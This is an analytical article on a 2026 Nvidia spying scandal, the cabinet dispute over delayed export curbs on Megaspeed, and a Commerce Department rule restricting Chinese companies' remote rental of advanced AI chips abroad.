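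Even there, silence is weaker evidence than he suggested, because it is informative only if people would have denied the story if it were false. Officials routinely refuse to discuss classified documents, whether or not a report about them is accurate. Rubio's silence is slightly stronger evidence because a simple denial would have helped the president he works for. But Rubio wanted tighter controls on China, and the story damaged the most influential opponent of that policy, so he had some reason not to dispute it even if parts of it were wrong.

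The level of detail is better evidence, because a newspaper that names the refueling stop, the person who gave the warning and the reason for its timing risks being contradicted by the many people on that plane. But the easily checked details, such as Huang's late invitation and where he boarded, were already public and would be correct whether or not Rubio spoke to Trump. Readers still depend on unnamed people for the account of the private conversation.

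Agreement among outlets supports Kennedy's argument more strongly for some parts of the story than for others. Several newsrooms obtained their own information about the memo, two did so for the conversation on the plane, and apparently only one did for the October briefing. His conclusion may well be right about much of the story, but his argument doesn't establish it.

Headlines quoted Kennedy's phrase "a lot of truth" but left out his statement that he didn't know. This made the remark seem firmer than it was, as if a Republican senator had confirmed something from inside the government. Readers also can't tell from the phrase alone whether Kennedy meant the affair, the spying or Trump's knowledge, and the amount of evidence for each is very different.

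The same thing happened to the underlying reports. The headline on Mesa's article says Trump was "briefed", while the first sentence says he was "reportedly briefed". The browser title of the Jerusalem Post's article said Trump "knew about China spying on Nvidia", which assumes both that he was aware of the spying and that it took place. The headline on the article itself was more careful. It said Trump had "received intelligence" and attributed this to a report.

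### Kennedy turns to the Commerce Department

*Sen. Kennedy Sums Up the Nvidia Scandal in His Unique Way* (Arama, 2026) reported on November 13 that Kennedy had called the scandal an "intergalactic freak show". Over the next week, he shifted his attention from what Trump knew to what Lutnick's department had done about Chinese access to chips.

In comments that *The Wall Street Journal* published on November 21, Kennedy said the department appeared to be "either incompetent, or they knew about it". On NBC's *Meet the Press* the next day, he stressed the word "appears" and said he didn't think the officials were incompetent. "It appears that they knowingly allowed this to happen," he concluded (Blehar, 2026, *John Kennedy Makes It Clear*). He wanted Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to testify together under oath.

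This accusation was much more serious than his remark on CNN, and it came from a senator of the president's own party. Stephen Hayes, the editor of The Dispatch, called it "extraordinary" and said there was "lots of evidence" for it, according to Raw Story's *GOP senator hits Trump admin with 'extraordinary allegation' in NBC interview* (2026). But the accusation concerned Commerce and didn't confirm that anyone had told Trump about Alice Huang. Kennedy also said he was less interested in talking to Jensen Huang.

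His choice between incompetence and complicity leaves out the possibility that Commerce was deferring to a criminal investigation. Commerce opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and unnamed sources say it paused the work in 2025 at the request of the Justice Department, which was running the criminal investigation. The two departments said in a joint statement on November 17, 2026 that Justice was leading the case, Public Trust Tracker reports. Such a pause could let shipments continue without anyone at Commerce wanting them to. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

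Kennedy questioned Jensen Huang at a Senate hearing on December 3. His one-liners drew laughter in the room and applause online, according to Gilmour (2026) in *'What Theater!' GOP Senator's 'Absolutely Brutal' Grilling of Jensen Huang*. Huang testified that he had not allowed Alice Huang unsupervised access to his devices, but conceded that he "needed to be more careful".

A transcript that House committees released the following day complicated that answer. In a December 1 interview, Huang had said yes when asked whether his devices had been in a room that Alice Huang could enter while he was asleep or elsewhere, and he named Shanghai as the likely place. Both statements can be true, since leaving a phone in a hotel room is different from handing it to someone, and neither shows that she used a device.

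On December 6, CNN's Jake Tapper asked Kennedy whether Huang had lied under oath. Kennedy replied, "I don't know. We're going to find out." The EconoTimes headline, *Kennedy Says Huang's Testimony Raised Questions About Whether He Misled Congress*, again sounds somewhat firmer than the quotation.

Kennedy said that if Lutnick couldn't adequately explain how Nvidia chips reached China, Congress could hand oversight of export controls to Bessent or Rubio. Both cabinet members wanted to sell less to China.

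## How the cabinet decided on new curbs and why they were delayed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whom Senator Kennedy suggested to oversee export controls instead of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had reportedly spent months trying to get Lutnick to use his existing powers. Caputo and Curi reported in Axios on November 11 that Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion three times in 2026 (in May, in August and on November 5), but Commerce had not carried it out. Their account relies on six unnamed sources, and Commerce disputes part of it. But Bessent has complained about the delay on the record, and Trump has partly conceded that Lutnick may have caused it.

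### How a decision becomes a restriction

The officials were mainly arguing about the Entity List, Commerce's blacklist of foreign companies that the government considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Once Megaspeed is on the list, American companies need a license to sell it technology (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). For a data center operator, that means losing access to new Nvidia chips and to American servers and network equipment.

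Formally, a committee decides whether to list a company. Commerce leads the committee, which also includes State, Defense and Energy and consults Treasury when appropriate. Under the export regulations, a majority vote is enough to add a name. For a general rule, such as a new limit on remote access, BIS writes the text and other departments review it. The president can settle disputes among his departments, but neither kind of restriction binds anyone until Commerce publishes it.

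Bessent said on CNBC on November 13 that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed "for months, but Commerce has the pen", in remarks posted by the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026). According to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026), he also said he was frustrated because Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. That describes the policy loosely, since BIS was licensing the H200, but the two chips have the same peak processing speed and differ mainly in memory.

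It is unclear whether Bessent's side had the votes. Of the four departments he named, only State and Defense are regular members of the committee. Treasury sometimes takes part, the Trade Representative doesn't belong to it, and he didn't mention Energy. None of the accounts mentions a committee vote on Megaspeed. If a majority favored listing it, Commerce could have prevented the listing only by not holding a vote or not publishing the result.

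Trump had the authority to overrule Lutnick, as Lutnick had acknowledged. In November 2025, Lutnick said Trump would decide whether Nvidia could sell the H200 to China after hearing from "lots of different advisers", according to Transport Topics' *Trump Reviews Nvidia's Bid to Sell Chips to China*.

The staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, would normally record a decision like this and follow up with the responsible department. In *Walling Off China* (2025), some officials told The Wire China that the administration had gutted the council, leaving technology policy toward China to the president's whim. Under those conditions, a spoken approval can easily lapse. Caputo and Curi mention no written order for any of the three approvals.

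### The approvals in May and August

Caputo and Curi report that White House and intelligence officials began urging Lutnick and his top advisers to act against Megaspeed in the fall of 2025, before Trump had approved anything. Officials also repeatedly warned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, in meetings of the departments' deputies. Kessler reportedly answered, "That's a decision for the secretary."

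Trump first approved action in May, the same month Lutnick reportedly received Rubio's memo about Jensen Huang. At a later meeting, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and White House officials pressed Lutnick and Kessler to go ahead. "They were refusing," a source told Caputo and Curi.

This approval is consistent with Trump's claim that he hadn't heard about Alice Huang in May, because he could have agreed to pursue companies suspected of smuggling without anyone mentioning a relationship. It is also consistent with his decision to license the H200, since diversion means evading the licensing system.

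Much less is known about August. Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved action that month, but they don't describe a meeting or say who attended.

Each of the three approvals came around the time of a meeting between Trump and Xi, in May, September and November. The timing might explain why the approvals kept stalling, since there was a diplomatic reason to wait each time. However, Trump and Xi met so often in 2026 that many other dates would also have been close to a summit.

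### What happened on November 5

Lutnick met Bessent, Hegseth, Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in the White House Situation Room on November 5, the Thursday after the midterm elections and a week after the first *New York Times* article about Alice Huang.

According to a source briefed on the meeting, Bessent asked, "How come Megaspeed isn't on the entities list?" Lutnick stammered, then said, "I don't know. I'll look into it." The others sided with Bessent. Lutnick seemed to agree but muttered that he needed to check with the president.

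That remark alarmed the others, the sources said, because Commerce had seemed ready to impose the controls before but had not done so. Someone proposed seeing Trump that day, and the group went to the Oval Office at about 5 p.m.

Trump called Elon Musk, whom Caputo and Curi describe as his technology adviser, and Musk supported the controls. Lutnick warned that the controls "will start a trade war with China". The others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Lutnick was the only person opposed, and Trump overruled him, saying, "Let's get it done."

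Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". The others told him the decision had been made and his job was to execute it. Six days later, one source said the decision still hadn't been carried out.

It isn't entirely clear what Trump had approved. Caputo and Curi describe a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting chips, with Megaspeed as the main example, but also refer more generally to "export controls". If the decision was that broad, Lutnick's offer to develop options was more reasonable than his colleagues suggested, because somebody had to choose the companies and write the measures. Even so, the decision's breadth would be a poor excuse for not listing Megaspeed, which Bessent had raised by name that afternoon.

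Later in the month, Commerce issued the November rule on remote access. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported on November 23 that Commerce had also put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The listing came at most 18 days after the Oval Office meeting, but about six months after Trump's first reported approval.

### How reliable the account is

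Some of Axios's six sources heard the discussions themselves, while others had only been briefed on them. Outside evidence supports the general picture in their detailed account. Bessent confirmed on television that several departments had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, although he didn't describe the Situation Room meeting. Before Axios published the full account, the *Financial Times* reported that Commerce was delaying the listing while other agencies pushed for it.

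More seriously, the sources may all have been on the same side, since everyone named as attending the Situation Room meeting except Lutnick wanted the new controls. Once the scandal broke, they also had a strong reason to show that the delay wasn't their fault. Bessent and Lutnick had been rivals since Trump's transition, when both wanted to be Treasury secretary, and they later clashed over trade policy. Hostile sources can still be accurate about who attended a meeting and what Trump decided, but their descriptions of Lutnick stammering and muttering deserve less trust.

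### The Commerce Department's response

Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. "This is false. Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation," its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told Caputo and Curi. When they published a fuller account later that day, she repeated the denial but didn't immediately comment on the other allegations, including the Oval Office meeting, Trump's three approvals and Lutnick's warning about a trade war.

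The department was responding to a different accusation when it claimed to have acted "strictly by the book." *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a *Times* report about the BIS agents investigating Megaspeed. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told them by email that Kessler had given the company permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book, according to a Commerce official.

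Some officials thought the contact had broken procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked for a pause. Caputo and Curi's summary of the *Times* reporting is harsher and assigns the blame very differently. They write that Kessler "abruptly stopped" the investigation after Nvidia intervened. Stanciuc's account is more useful because it gives the order of events and includes Kessler's reply.

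Commerce defended itself more fully in a November 17 joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). The departments said Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in person with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. Justice then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

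The departments credited this to the "excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick, although the case began before he took office. They also said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, and that Commerce's penalties in export cases were 18 times as high as under President Biden.

Those figures are fair evidence that the administration didn't ignore smuggling. They don't address Bessent's complaint, though, because prosecutions punish past shipments rather than restricting future ones, as a listing would. Nvidia's "no sell" decision is more relevant. If Nvidia, Megaspeed's main supplier, had stopped selling to it in June 2025, a listing a year later would have had less effect. But the listing would still have covered other American suppliers, and Nvidia couldn't have reversed it.

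### Trump's defense of Lutnick

The White House backed Lutnick the day after the Axios reports. An official said Trump had "complete confidence" in him and praised his work on trade and tariffs (Curi, 2026, *Trump sticks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick despite Nvidia inaction*). The quoted defense did not mention chip controls. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Lutnick and Kessler explain why they hadn't closed the loopholes in the rules, and congressional Republicans were also scrutinizing Lutnick (Lim, 2026, *Trump stands by Duffy and Lutnick after FAA ground stop*).

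On November 16, Trump said he didn't plan to replace Lutnick. "He's done a very good job," he said, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says He Has No Plans to Fire Lutnick* (2026). But Public Trust Tracker records that he also said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." This is the closest thing to an official acknowledgment that Lutnick held up the action, but it is a weak one, because Trump could have been playing down a delay he knew about or repeating what he had read in the press.

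Trump also said that Bessent and Lutnick had "different views" on China, according to an AFP report that EconoTimes relayed in *Trump's Cabinet Disputes Span Air Travel, Iran War and China Policy* (2026). If Trump had already settled the matter on November 5, as Axios reported, Lutnick's views no longer gave him a reason not to act, and the episode was more than the ordinary policy disagreement that Trump's remark suggests.

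Trump's support for Lutnick lasted at least into December, though Talking Points Memo's *Trump Is Not Going to Pin Nvidia Blame on Lutnick* (2026) added "For Now" to its headline. Lutnick was with Trump on December 4 when the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC broke ground in Arizona, according to Datoc's *Lutnick stands by Trump's side at TSMC groundbreaking event* (2026).

### Why the action took so long

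#### Deference to the criminal investigation

A criminal investigation can be a good reason to delay a listing. Blacklisting a company warns its executives and suppliers, and may force the government to reveal some of what it knows. The Justice Department reportedly asked Commerce to pause its work in 2025.

Even so, this explanation fits the events of 2026 poorly. The reported request covered Commerce's investigation, and the joint statement didn't cite the criminal case as a reason for keeping Megaspeed off the Entity List, though it was the obvious place to do so. Lutnick reportedly didn't mention the case on November 5 either, when it would have been a much better answer than "I don't know". Secrecy can't have mattered much after agents inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang in June 2025. Commerce also listed the company less than a week after the two departments described the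 criminal case as ongoing.

Justice may have withdrawn an objection in November, but neither Justice nor Commerce has said that there was one. Deference to prosecutors probably explains at most some of the caution in late 2025. It can't explain why Commerce didn't act against other companies suspected of diversion, unless they were also under criminal investigation.

#### Obstruction by Lutnick

The case against Lutnick is stronger. The sources describe Trump repeatedly approving action that Commerce then failed to take. Kessler said the decision was Lutnick's, and Bessent publicly blamed Lutnick's department. Commerce acted quickly in late November, which also suggests that no legal or technical obstacle had required months of work.

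Lutnick had a policy reason to resist the controls, which he thought would restart the trade war. Other sources told Caputo and Curi that he had spent a year "undoing" his colleagues' efforts against Megaspeed for this reason. The fear was reasonable, because China can retaliate by restricting exports such as the rare earth metals that American manufacturers need. But Bessent, who was leading the trade talks with Beijing, still favored the listing, which suggests the risk was more manageable than Lutnick claimed.

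Obstruction by Lutnick would not by itself explain why Trump praised him. If Lutnick had defied three presidential decisions, and the third had become a national scandal, Trump would have had every reason to fire or at least rebuke him.

#### Trump changing his mind

Lutnick may not have been defying Trump. One official told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had earlier gone to Trump alone to talk him out of the restrictions. The official gave this as an example of stalling, but if Trump agreed with Lutnick at that meeting, Lutnick was following Trump's most recent instruction, and "I need to check with the president" was a sensible thing to say.

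Commerce's wider record fits this explanation fairly well. As of November 11, it hadn't added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year. The pause began at roughly the time of Trump and Xi's October 2025 trade truce, and national security officials complained that the administration was avoiding listings to keep from antagonizing China. Such a long and complete freeze looks more like presidential policy than one secretary's own initiative. Catherine Rampell, an editor at The Bulwark, also found it telling that Trump hadn't used Lutnick as a convenient scapegoat, and raised the possibility that Trump had sent a private signal, according to Raw Story's *Trump implicated himself in major scandal by sparing Howard Lutnick* (2026).

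The direct evidence is weak, however, because it comes from one unnamed official, who didn't say when the private meeting took place or, in the quoted remarks, whether Lutnick succeeded. Trump approved action again in August and November, so any change of mind was temporary. Rampell's inference is also weak, because Trump often keeps officials he likes through a scandal, and firing Lutnick days before the summit would have drawn more attention to the scandal.

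Lutnick probably did stall, and Trump probably let him. Trump could let the delay continue without reversing himself, by approving the controls when Bessent and Rubio were in the room and not asking about them afterward. By August, if Axios has the dates right, he had to approve the controls a second time after approving them in May, so he had good reason to know that Commerce hadn't acted. If he had cared much about the result, he could have given Lutnick a deadline.

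## The November rule on remote use of advanced chips

On Monday, November 16, eleven days after Trump reportedly told Lutnick to go ahead, BIS released a rule aimed at Chinese companies' rental of American chips in foreign data centers. Blacklisting Megaspeed could not solve this problem, because many data centers offer them and a customer that loses one supplier can look for another. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

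The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" two other parts of the government, the National Security Council and the Treasury Department. This is an odd thing for an agency to write about its own regulation. Commerce may have wanted to give Bessent credit, or to tell Beijing and the chip industry that Lutnick, who had warned of a trade war, did not write the rule. Either way, the wording fits Axios's account of which officials wanted new controls.

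The Huang scandal probably sped up the rule more than it caused it, although Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. On November 12, two people familiar with the process said Commerce was already finishing the rule, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. The text is 132 pages long, so officials probably started writing it more than a week earlier.

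### The gap in the old rules

Renting a server in another country does not move chips across a border. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had not abandoned that position after the AI chip controls of 2022, so foreign data centers could rent chips to customers in countries where exporting the chips required a license.

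The old rules covered chips for Chinese companies' own data centers abroad. Alibaba could not freely buy Blackwell chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

Megaspeed's rental business used data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that controls on physical exports left China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The House has passed his bill to extend export controls to remote access.

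John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the new rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but renting is not smuggling, and BIS's published opinions are strong evidence that ordinary rentals were legal. Their legality is not completely settled, though, because BIS now makes assertions about the legal status of earlier projects that served Chinese companies remotely. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If BIS tried to punish those projects, the operators could cite its own opinions in their defense.

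### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, which has legal force while the public comments on it. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. BIS skipped the usual round of comments beforehand, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Its main provision requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the sender knows that the center will supply "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. The provision covers the AI chips that already need a license for China, computers that contain them, and related software and technology.

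The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on where the data center is. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries, but that would have added little, since chips for China already needed a license.

BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million in total processing performance, added up over all the chips involved. A B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit is

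$$12{,}000{,}000 / 36{,}000 \approx 333$$

The limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s, which are older than B200s. It applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unit.

A few hundred B200s can run a finished model for many users, but training a leading model takes thousands. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 300 in each of ten unconnected data centers without anyone needing a license. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. Running finished models would be much easier, so the rule probably restricts training more than everyday use.

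In the export regulations, "knows" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking questions.

BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial for a Chinese company that wants chips for its own foreign data center. The difference is strange because the company could use the chips for the same work in both cases.

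The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show people. BIS says they don't pose the same security threat. That may be true of the software, but the same chips can also train a language model, and several of China's largest AI developers run shopping or social media businesses. A data center would have to know both who its customer was and what the customer was computing to be sure the exemption applied.

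A second provision requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of the end customer. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Singapore, for instance, has confirmed that it investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second provision if the exporter meets reporting requirements, but they are not exempt from the first. An American cloud company can stock its Malaysian data center with chips without a license for Malaysia, but a license is still necessary if it will rent more than the limit to ByteDance.

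The rule also affects Chinese chip designers. Chip factories already had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted data center chip. BIS has now reduced the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent is from a country to which AI chip exports require a license. Without this change, a Chinese company that could not rent Nvidia's chips might have had its own chips made abroad.

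Finally, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's January 2025 worldwide licensing system, which would also have controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the repeal makes little practical difference. Still, it shows that the administration wanted narrower controls than its predecessor, even while it was closing a gap.

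The rule leaves open at least two ways for Chinese companies to use American chips. It did not withdraw the policy of licensing H200s for sale to China. It also appears not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and delivering a chip to a data center in Virginia is none of these. US authorities could, however, investigate an operator in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia.

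### Renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese AI company wants to train a model on 1,024 B200s, and a Malaysian-owned data center offers to buy the chips and rent them out. The chips' combined score is about 37 million, roughly three times the limit.

Before November 19, the Malaysian company could import the chips without a US license, because neither the destination nor the buyer was restricted. The Chinese company would then upload its code and training data, run the job over the internet, and download the finished model. BIS didn't consider the rental an export, so nobody had to tell the agency who the customer was.

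Now the exporter needs a license both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because they will serve a Chinese company. The exporter has to find out who the data center's customers are and who ultimately owns those customers. BIS then decides whether to allow the shipment.

If the chips were already in Malaysia, there would be no shipment to block. BIS therefore treats the new rental as a change of use and requires the data center to get a license for it. This lets the rule cover remote access without declaring that renting a server is an export. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but has not entirely abandoned it.

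A data center that was already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies has 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". BIS can try to stop the owner from buying the next generation of chips, though it can't switch off servers in Malaysia.

The answer changes with the details of the arrangement:

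| Arrangement, with an ordinary commercial customer | Before the rule | Since November 19 |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports 1,024 B200s and has no Chinese customers | No license | License for Malaysia |
| It imports them to rent to a Chinese company | No license | License for Malaysia and for the rental |
| An American-owned company in Malaysia does the same | No license | License for the rental, and reporting |
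| A Japanese company does the same in Japan | No license | License for the rental |
| A Malaysian company rents 300 B200s it already owns to a Chinese company, and no others | No license | No license |
| A Chinese company imports B200s for its own data center in Malaysia | License, with a presumption of denial | License still required |

The data center provision matters most in the Japanese case. Without it, Chinese demand could have moved from Malaysia to a country that wasn't on the list of five.

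### Lutnick's discretion

According to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, the rule leaves Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. This is mostly right, because Commerce decides each application on its merits, can add countries to the list, and can choose among several penalties for governments that tolerate evasion. But the text of the rule fixes the computing limit, the first five countries on the list, and the test for who counts as a Chinese customer.

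The rule places a lot of trust in a secretary who had reportedly failed to carry out three presidential approvals. He could approve most rentals and still claim the system was strict, or he could refuse nearly all of them, which would please Bessent and Rubio but leave data center companies unable to predict what BIS would allow.

The text partly addresses this objection. Before adding a country, Lutnick has to consult the secretary of state or the national security adviser, and Rubio holds both jobs. The State Department also helps review license applications. And if Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as BIS says, the officials who had complained about Lutnick apparently accepted this much discretion, perhaps because BIS issues the licenses.

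These checks are better at restraining Lutnick than at making him act. If Rubio wanted to add a sixth country, he would again have to wait for Commerce to do it.

### Whether BIS can enforce it

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raised doubts about the government's choice of countries and its ability to enforce the rule. Enforcement is difficult because an inspector can count the chips in a data center but can't see who is using them.

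A Chinese company might rent chips through a Singaporean subsidiary or a reseller with no visible connection to China. The rule covers both cases because it applies to indirect access and to a customer's ultimate parent, but someone still has to discover the connection to enforce it. Senators have proposed making the Commerce Department track where AI chips are. That could help against smuggling but wouldn't do much about remote use, since the chips stay where the exporter said they would be.

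BIS relies mainly on companies to check their customers. Exporters and data centers must perform "robust due diligence," which includes checking for any indirect ownership from the embargoed countries. The bureau has relied on information from companies before, and applicants rated the risk of diversion as low in all 21 applications to sell H200s and MI325Xs to Chinese companies. A data center has even less reason to investigate a customer who pays for hundreds of chips.

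The administration is trying to deter evasion by threatening penalties. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing, or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put companies that take part on the Entity List. These threats are probably quite effective against large operators, which need new chips every year or two and would lose a lot if cut off, but they are much weaker against a shell company set up for a single order.

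On November 20, Bessent said that "the remote access has been curtailed", PBS News reports. By then the rule had been in force for one day, and data centers with existing Chinese customers had almost three months left to get a license. By early December there was no sign that BIS had amended the rule, published further guidance on it or penalized anyone under it. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed later in November in a separate measure.

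The February deadline will be a better test. But if BIS receives few applications, it may be hard to tell whether data centers have dropped their Chinese customers or are ignoring the rule.

### The cost to American companies

The administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after complaints from industry and American allies, and companies could raise similar objections to the November rule before the comment period ends. A Malaysian or Brazilian data center now has to wait for a US license even if it has no Chinese customers. Nvidia said its H200 licenses took more than half a year. If licenses under the new rule took as long, some buyers would probably order fewer American chips or build in another country. Nvidia would also lose sales to data centers that had planned to rent to Chinese companies.

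BIS says the United States remains committed to promoting American technology abroad for legitimate commercial purposes. The exemptions partly support this. American-owned data centers are exempt from the five-country requirement, so they may take business from local competitors, and Nvidia would then sell many of the same chips to different buyers. The rule also gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

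The commercial objection is hard to separate from the security argument because both depend on how much of Southeast Asia's demand for chips came from Chinese renters. Nvidia will suffer serious losses from their departure only if that share was large, which would also mean that the gap in the controls was serious.

### China's response

Two Chinese ministries condemned the rule on Tuesday, November 17. The Commerce Ministry accused the US of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls, and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It also said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two countries' leaders, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry said it hoped to resolve the matter through consultation, but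 China would take countermeasures if the US insisted on "going its own way".

Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the US was applying its laws to business in other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The second complaint has some merit, because the rule restricts which Chinese customers a Malaysian company may serve in Malaysia. The US can do this only because the company needs American technology.

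Neither ministry named a countermeasure or set a deadline. The Commerce Ministry also didn't specify whether its condition required the US to withdraw the rule, enforce it leniently or just not add to it. This left Xi plenty of room to bargain when he met Trump two days later. China's first response was much milder than the trade war Lutnick had reportedly predicted, although China could still retaliate once BIS started refusing licenses.

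Beijing had kept most of the licensed H200s out of mainland China, partly to protect Chinese chip designers, yet it objected when the US restricted access to better chips abroad. It may oppose American controls on principle, regardless of which chips it wants Chinese companies to use. But it may also have valued the rentals, which gave those companies access to Blackwell chips that they could not legally import.

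Trump did not seem eager for a confrontation either. On November 16, the day BIS released the rule and he left for Asia, he suggested that any delay by Lutnick was meant to avoid a "blow up" with China. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," he said, "and I understand both sides of it."

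## What Trump said about export controls and Nvidia on the China trip

Before Trump left for Asia, his officials tried to keep chips and the scandal out of his talks with Xi. "We do not negotiate American export controls," a senior official told reporters on Friday, November 13, according to Mollman. Two officials said the same day that they didn't expect Trump to raise the allegations about Alice Huang, but on Monday Trump said he might.

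The official's claim was already doubtful given the administration's record. Under the October 2025 trade truce, the US suspended for a year a rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended some of its own export controls in return. The official may have meant only that the remote access limits BIS released three days later were not up for negotiation.

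### Leaving Washington on November 16

Trump took questions about the scandal at the White House before his helicopter left. Asked whether he trusted the intelligence on Alice Huang, he said, "I don't know that she's a Chinese spy," and added, "We'll determine that." He also denied that Rubio had briefed him. He said he doubted the allegation because people call any beautiful woman from China a spy. That doesn't address the intercepted communications CNN had reported, though it may be a fair complaint about some investigators.

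Trump was much more certain about the consequences. Hindustan Times' *Trump says Jensen Huang scandal did not put US security 'at risk'* (2026) reports that he saw no threat to national security. But if the government still had to determine whether she was a spy, it couldn't yet know what information, if any, had reached Beijing.

Trump said of Jensen Huang's possible return to Nvidia, "I would not mind that." He thought Huang had "learned a big lesson". This sounded more like a kind word for a friend than a plan. A day earlier, Dan Ives, an analyst known for his optimism about Nvidia, had told *Newsweek* that he saw "no chance" of a comeback. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was calling for a shake-up of the company's leadership. Huang was chief executive again a week later.

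Trump also defended allowing some chip sales to China. He treated Huang's lobbying as ordinary business, saying "what he wants to do is sell chips". It probably was, but members of Congress were asking whether Chinese intelligence had tried to influence the lobbying.

### The stop in Manila

Trump was due to arrive in the Philippines, his first stop, on the evening of Tuesday, November 17. His schedule included talks with the leaders of Japan, India and Australia, a trade agreement with Thailand, and a dinner of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to ABC News' *Trump heads to Asia for 2nd high-stakes meeting with Chinese President Xi* (2026).

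The dinner came at an awkward time because four of the association's members, Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, were among the five countries that BIS had just singled out in the November rule. The published plans for Manila covered security and trade but didn't mention chips.

During the trip, Trump backed Nvidia's plan for a board committee on national security and export controls, according to *Trump talks export controls, Nvidia on historic trip to the Far East* (Mack, 2026). Such a committee can supervise Nvidia's own sales but has little power over what a customer in Singapore does with the chips afterward.

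Jensen Huang had flown to China with Trump in May, but he wasn't on this trip. Elon Musk was due to join Trump for part of the visit. If Axios's account of November 5 is right, Trump had replaced a businessman who lobbied against tighter controls with one who had supported them two weeks earlier. Officials didn't say why Musk was going and mentioned only his business interests in China, so there is little reason to read much into the change.

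### Dinner with Xi and the Fox interview

Trump landed in Shenzhen on November 18. American officials had expected a minister to greet him, but Xi came to the airport himself. Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They then attended a banquet for leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit.

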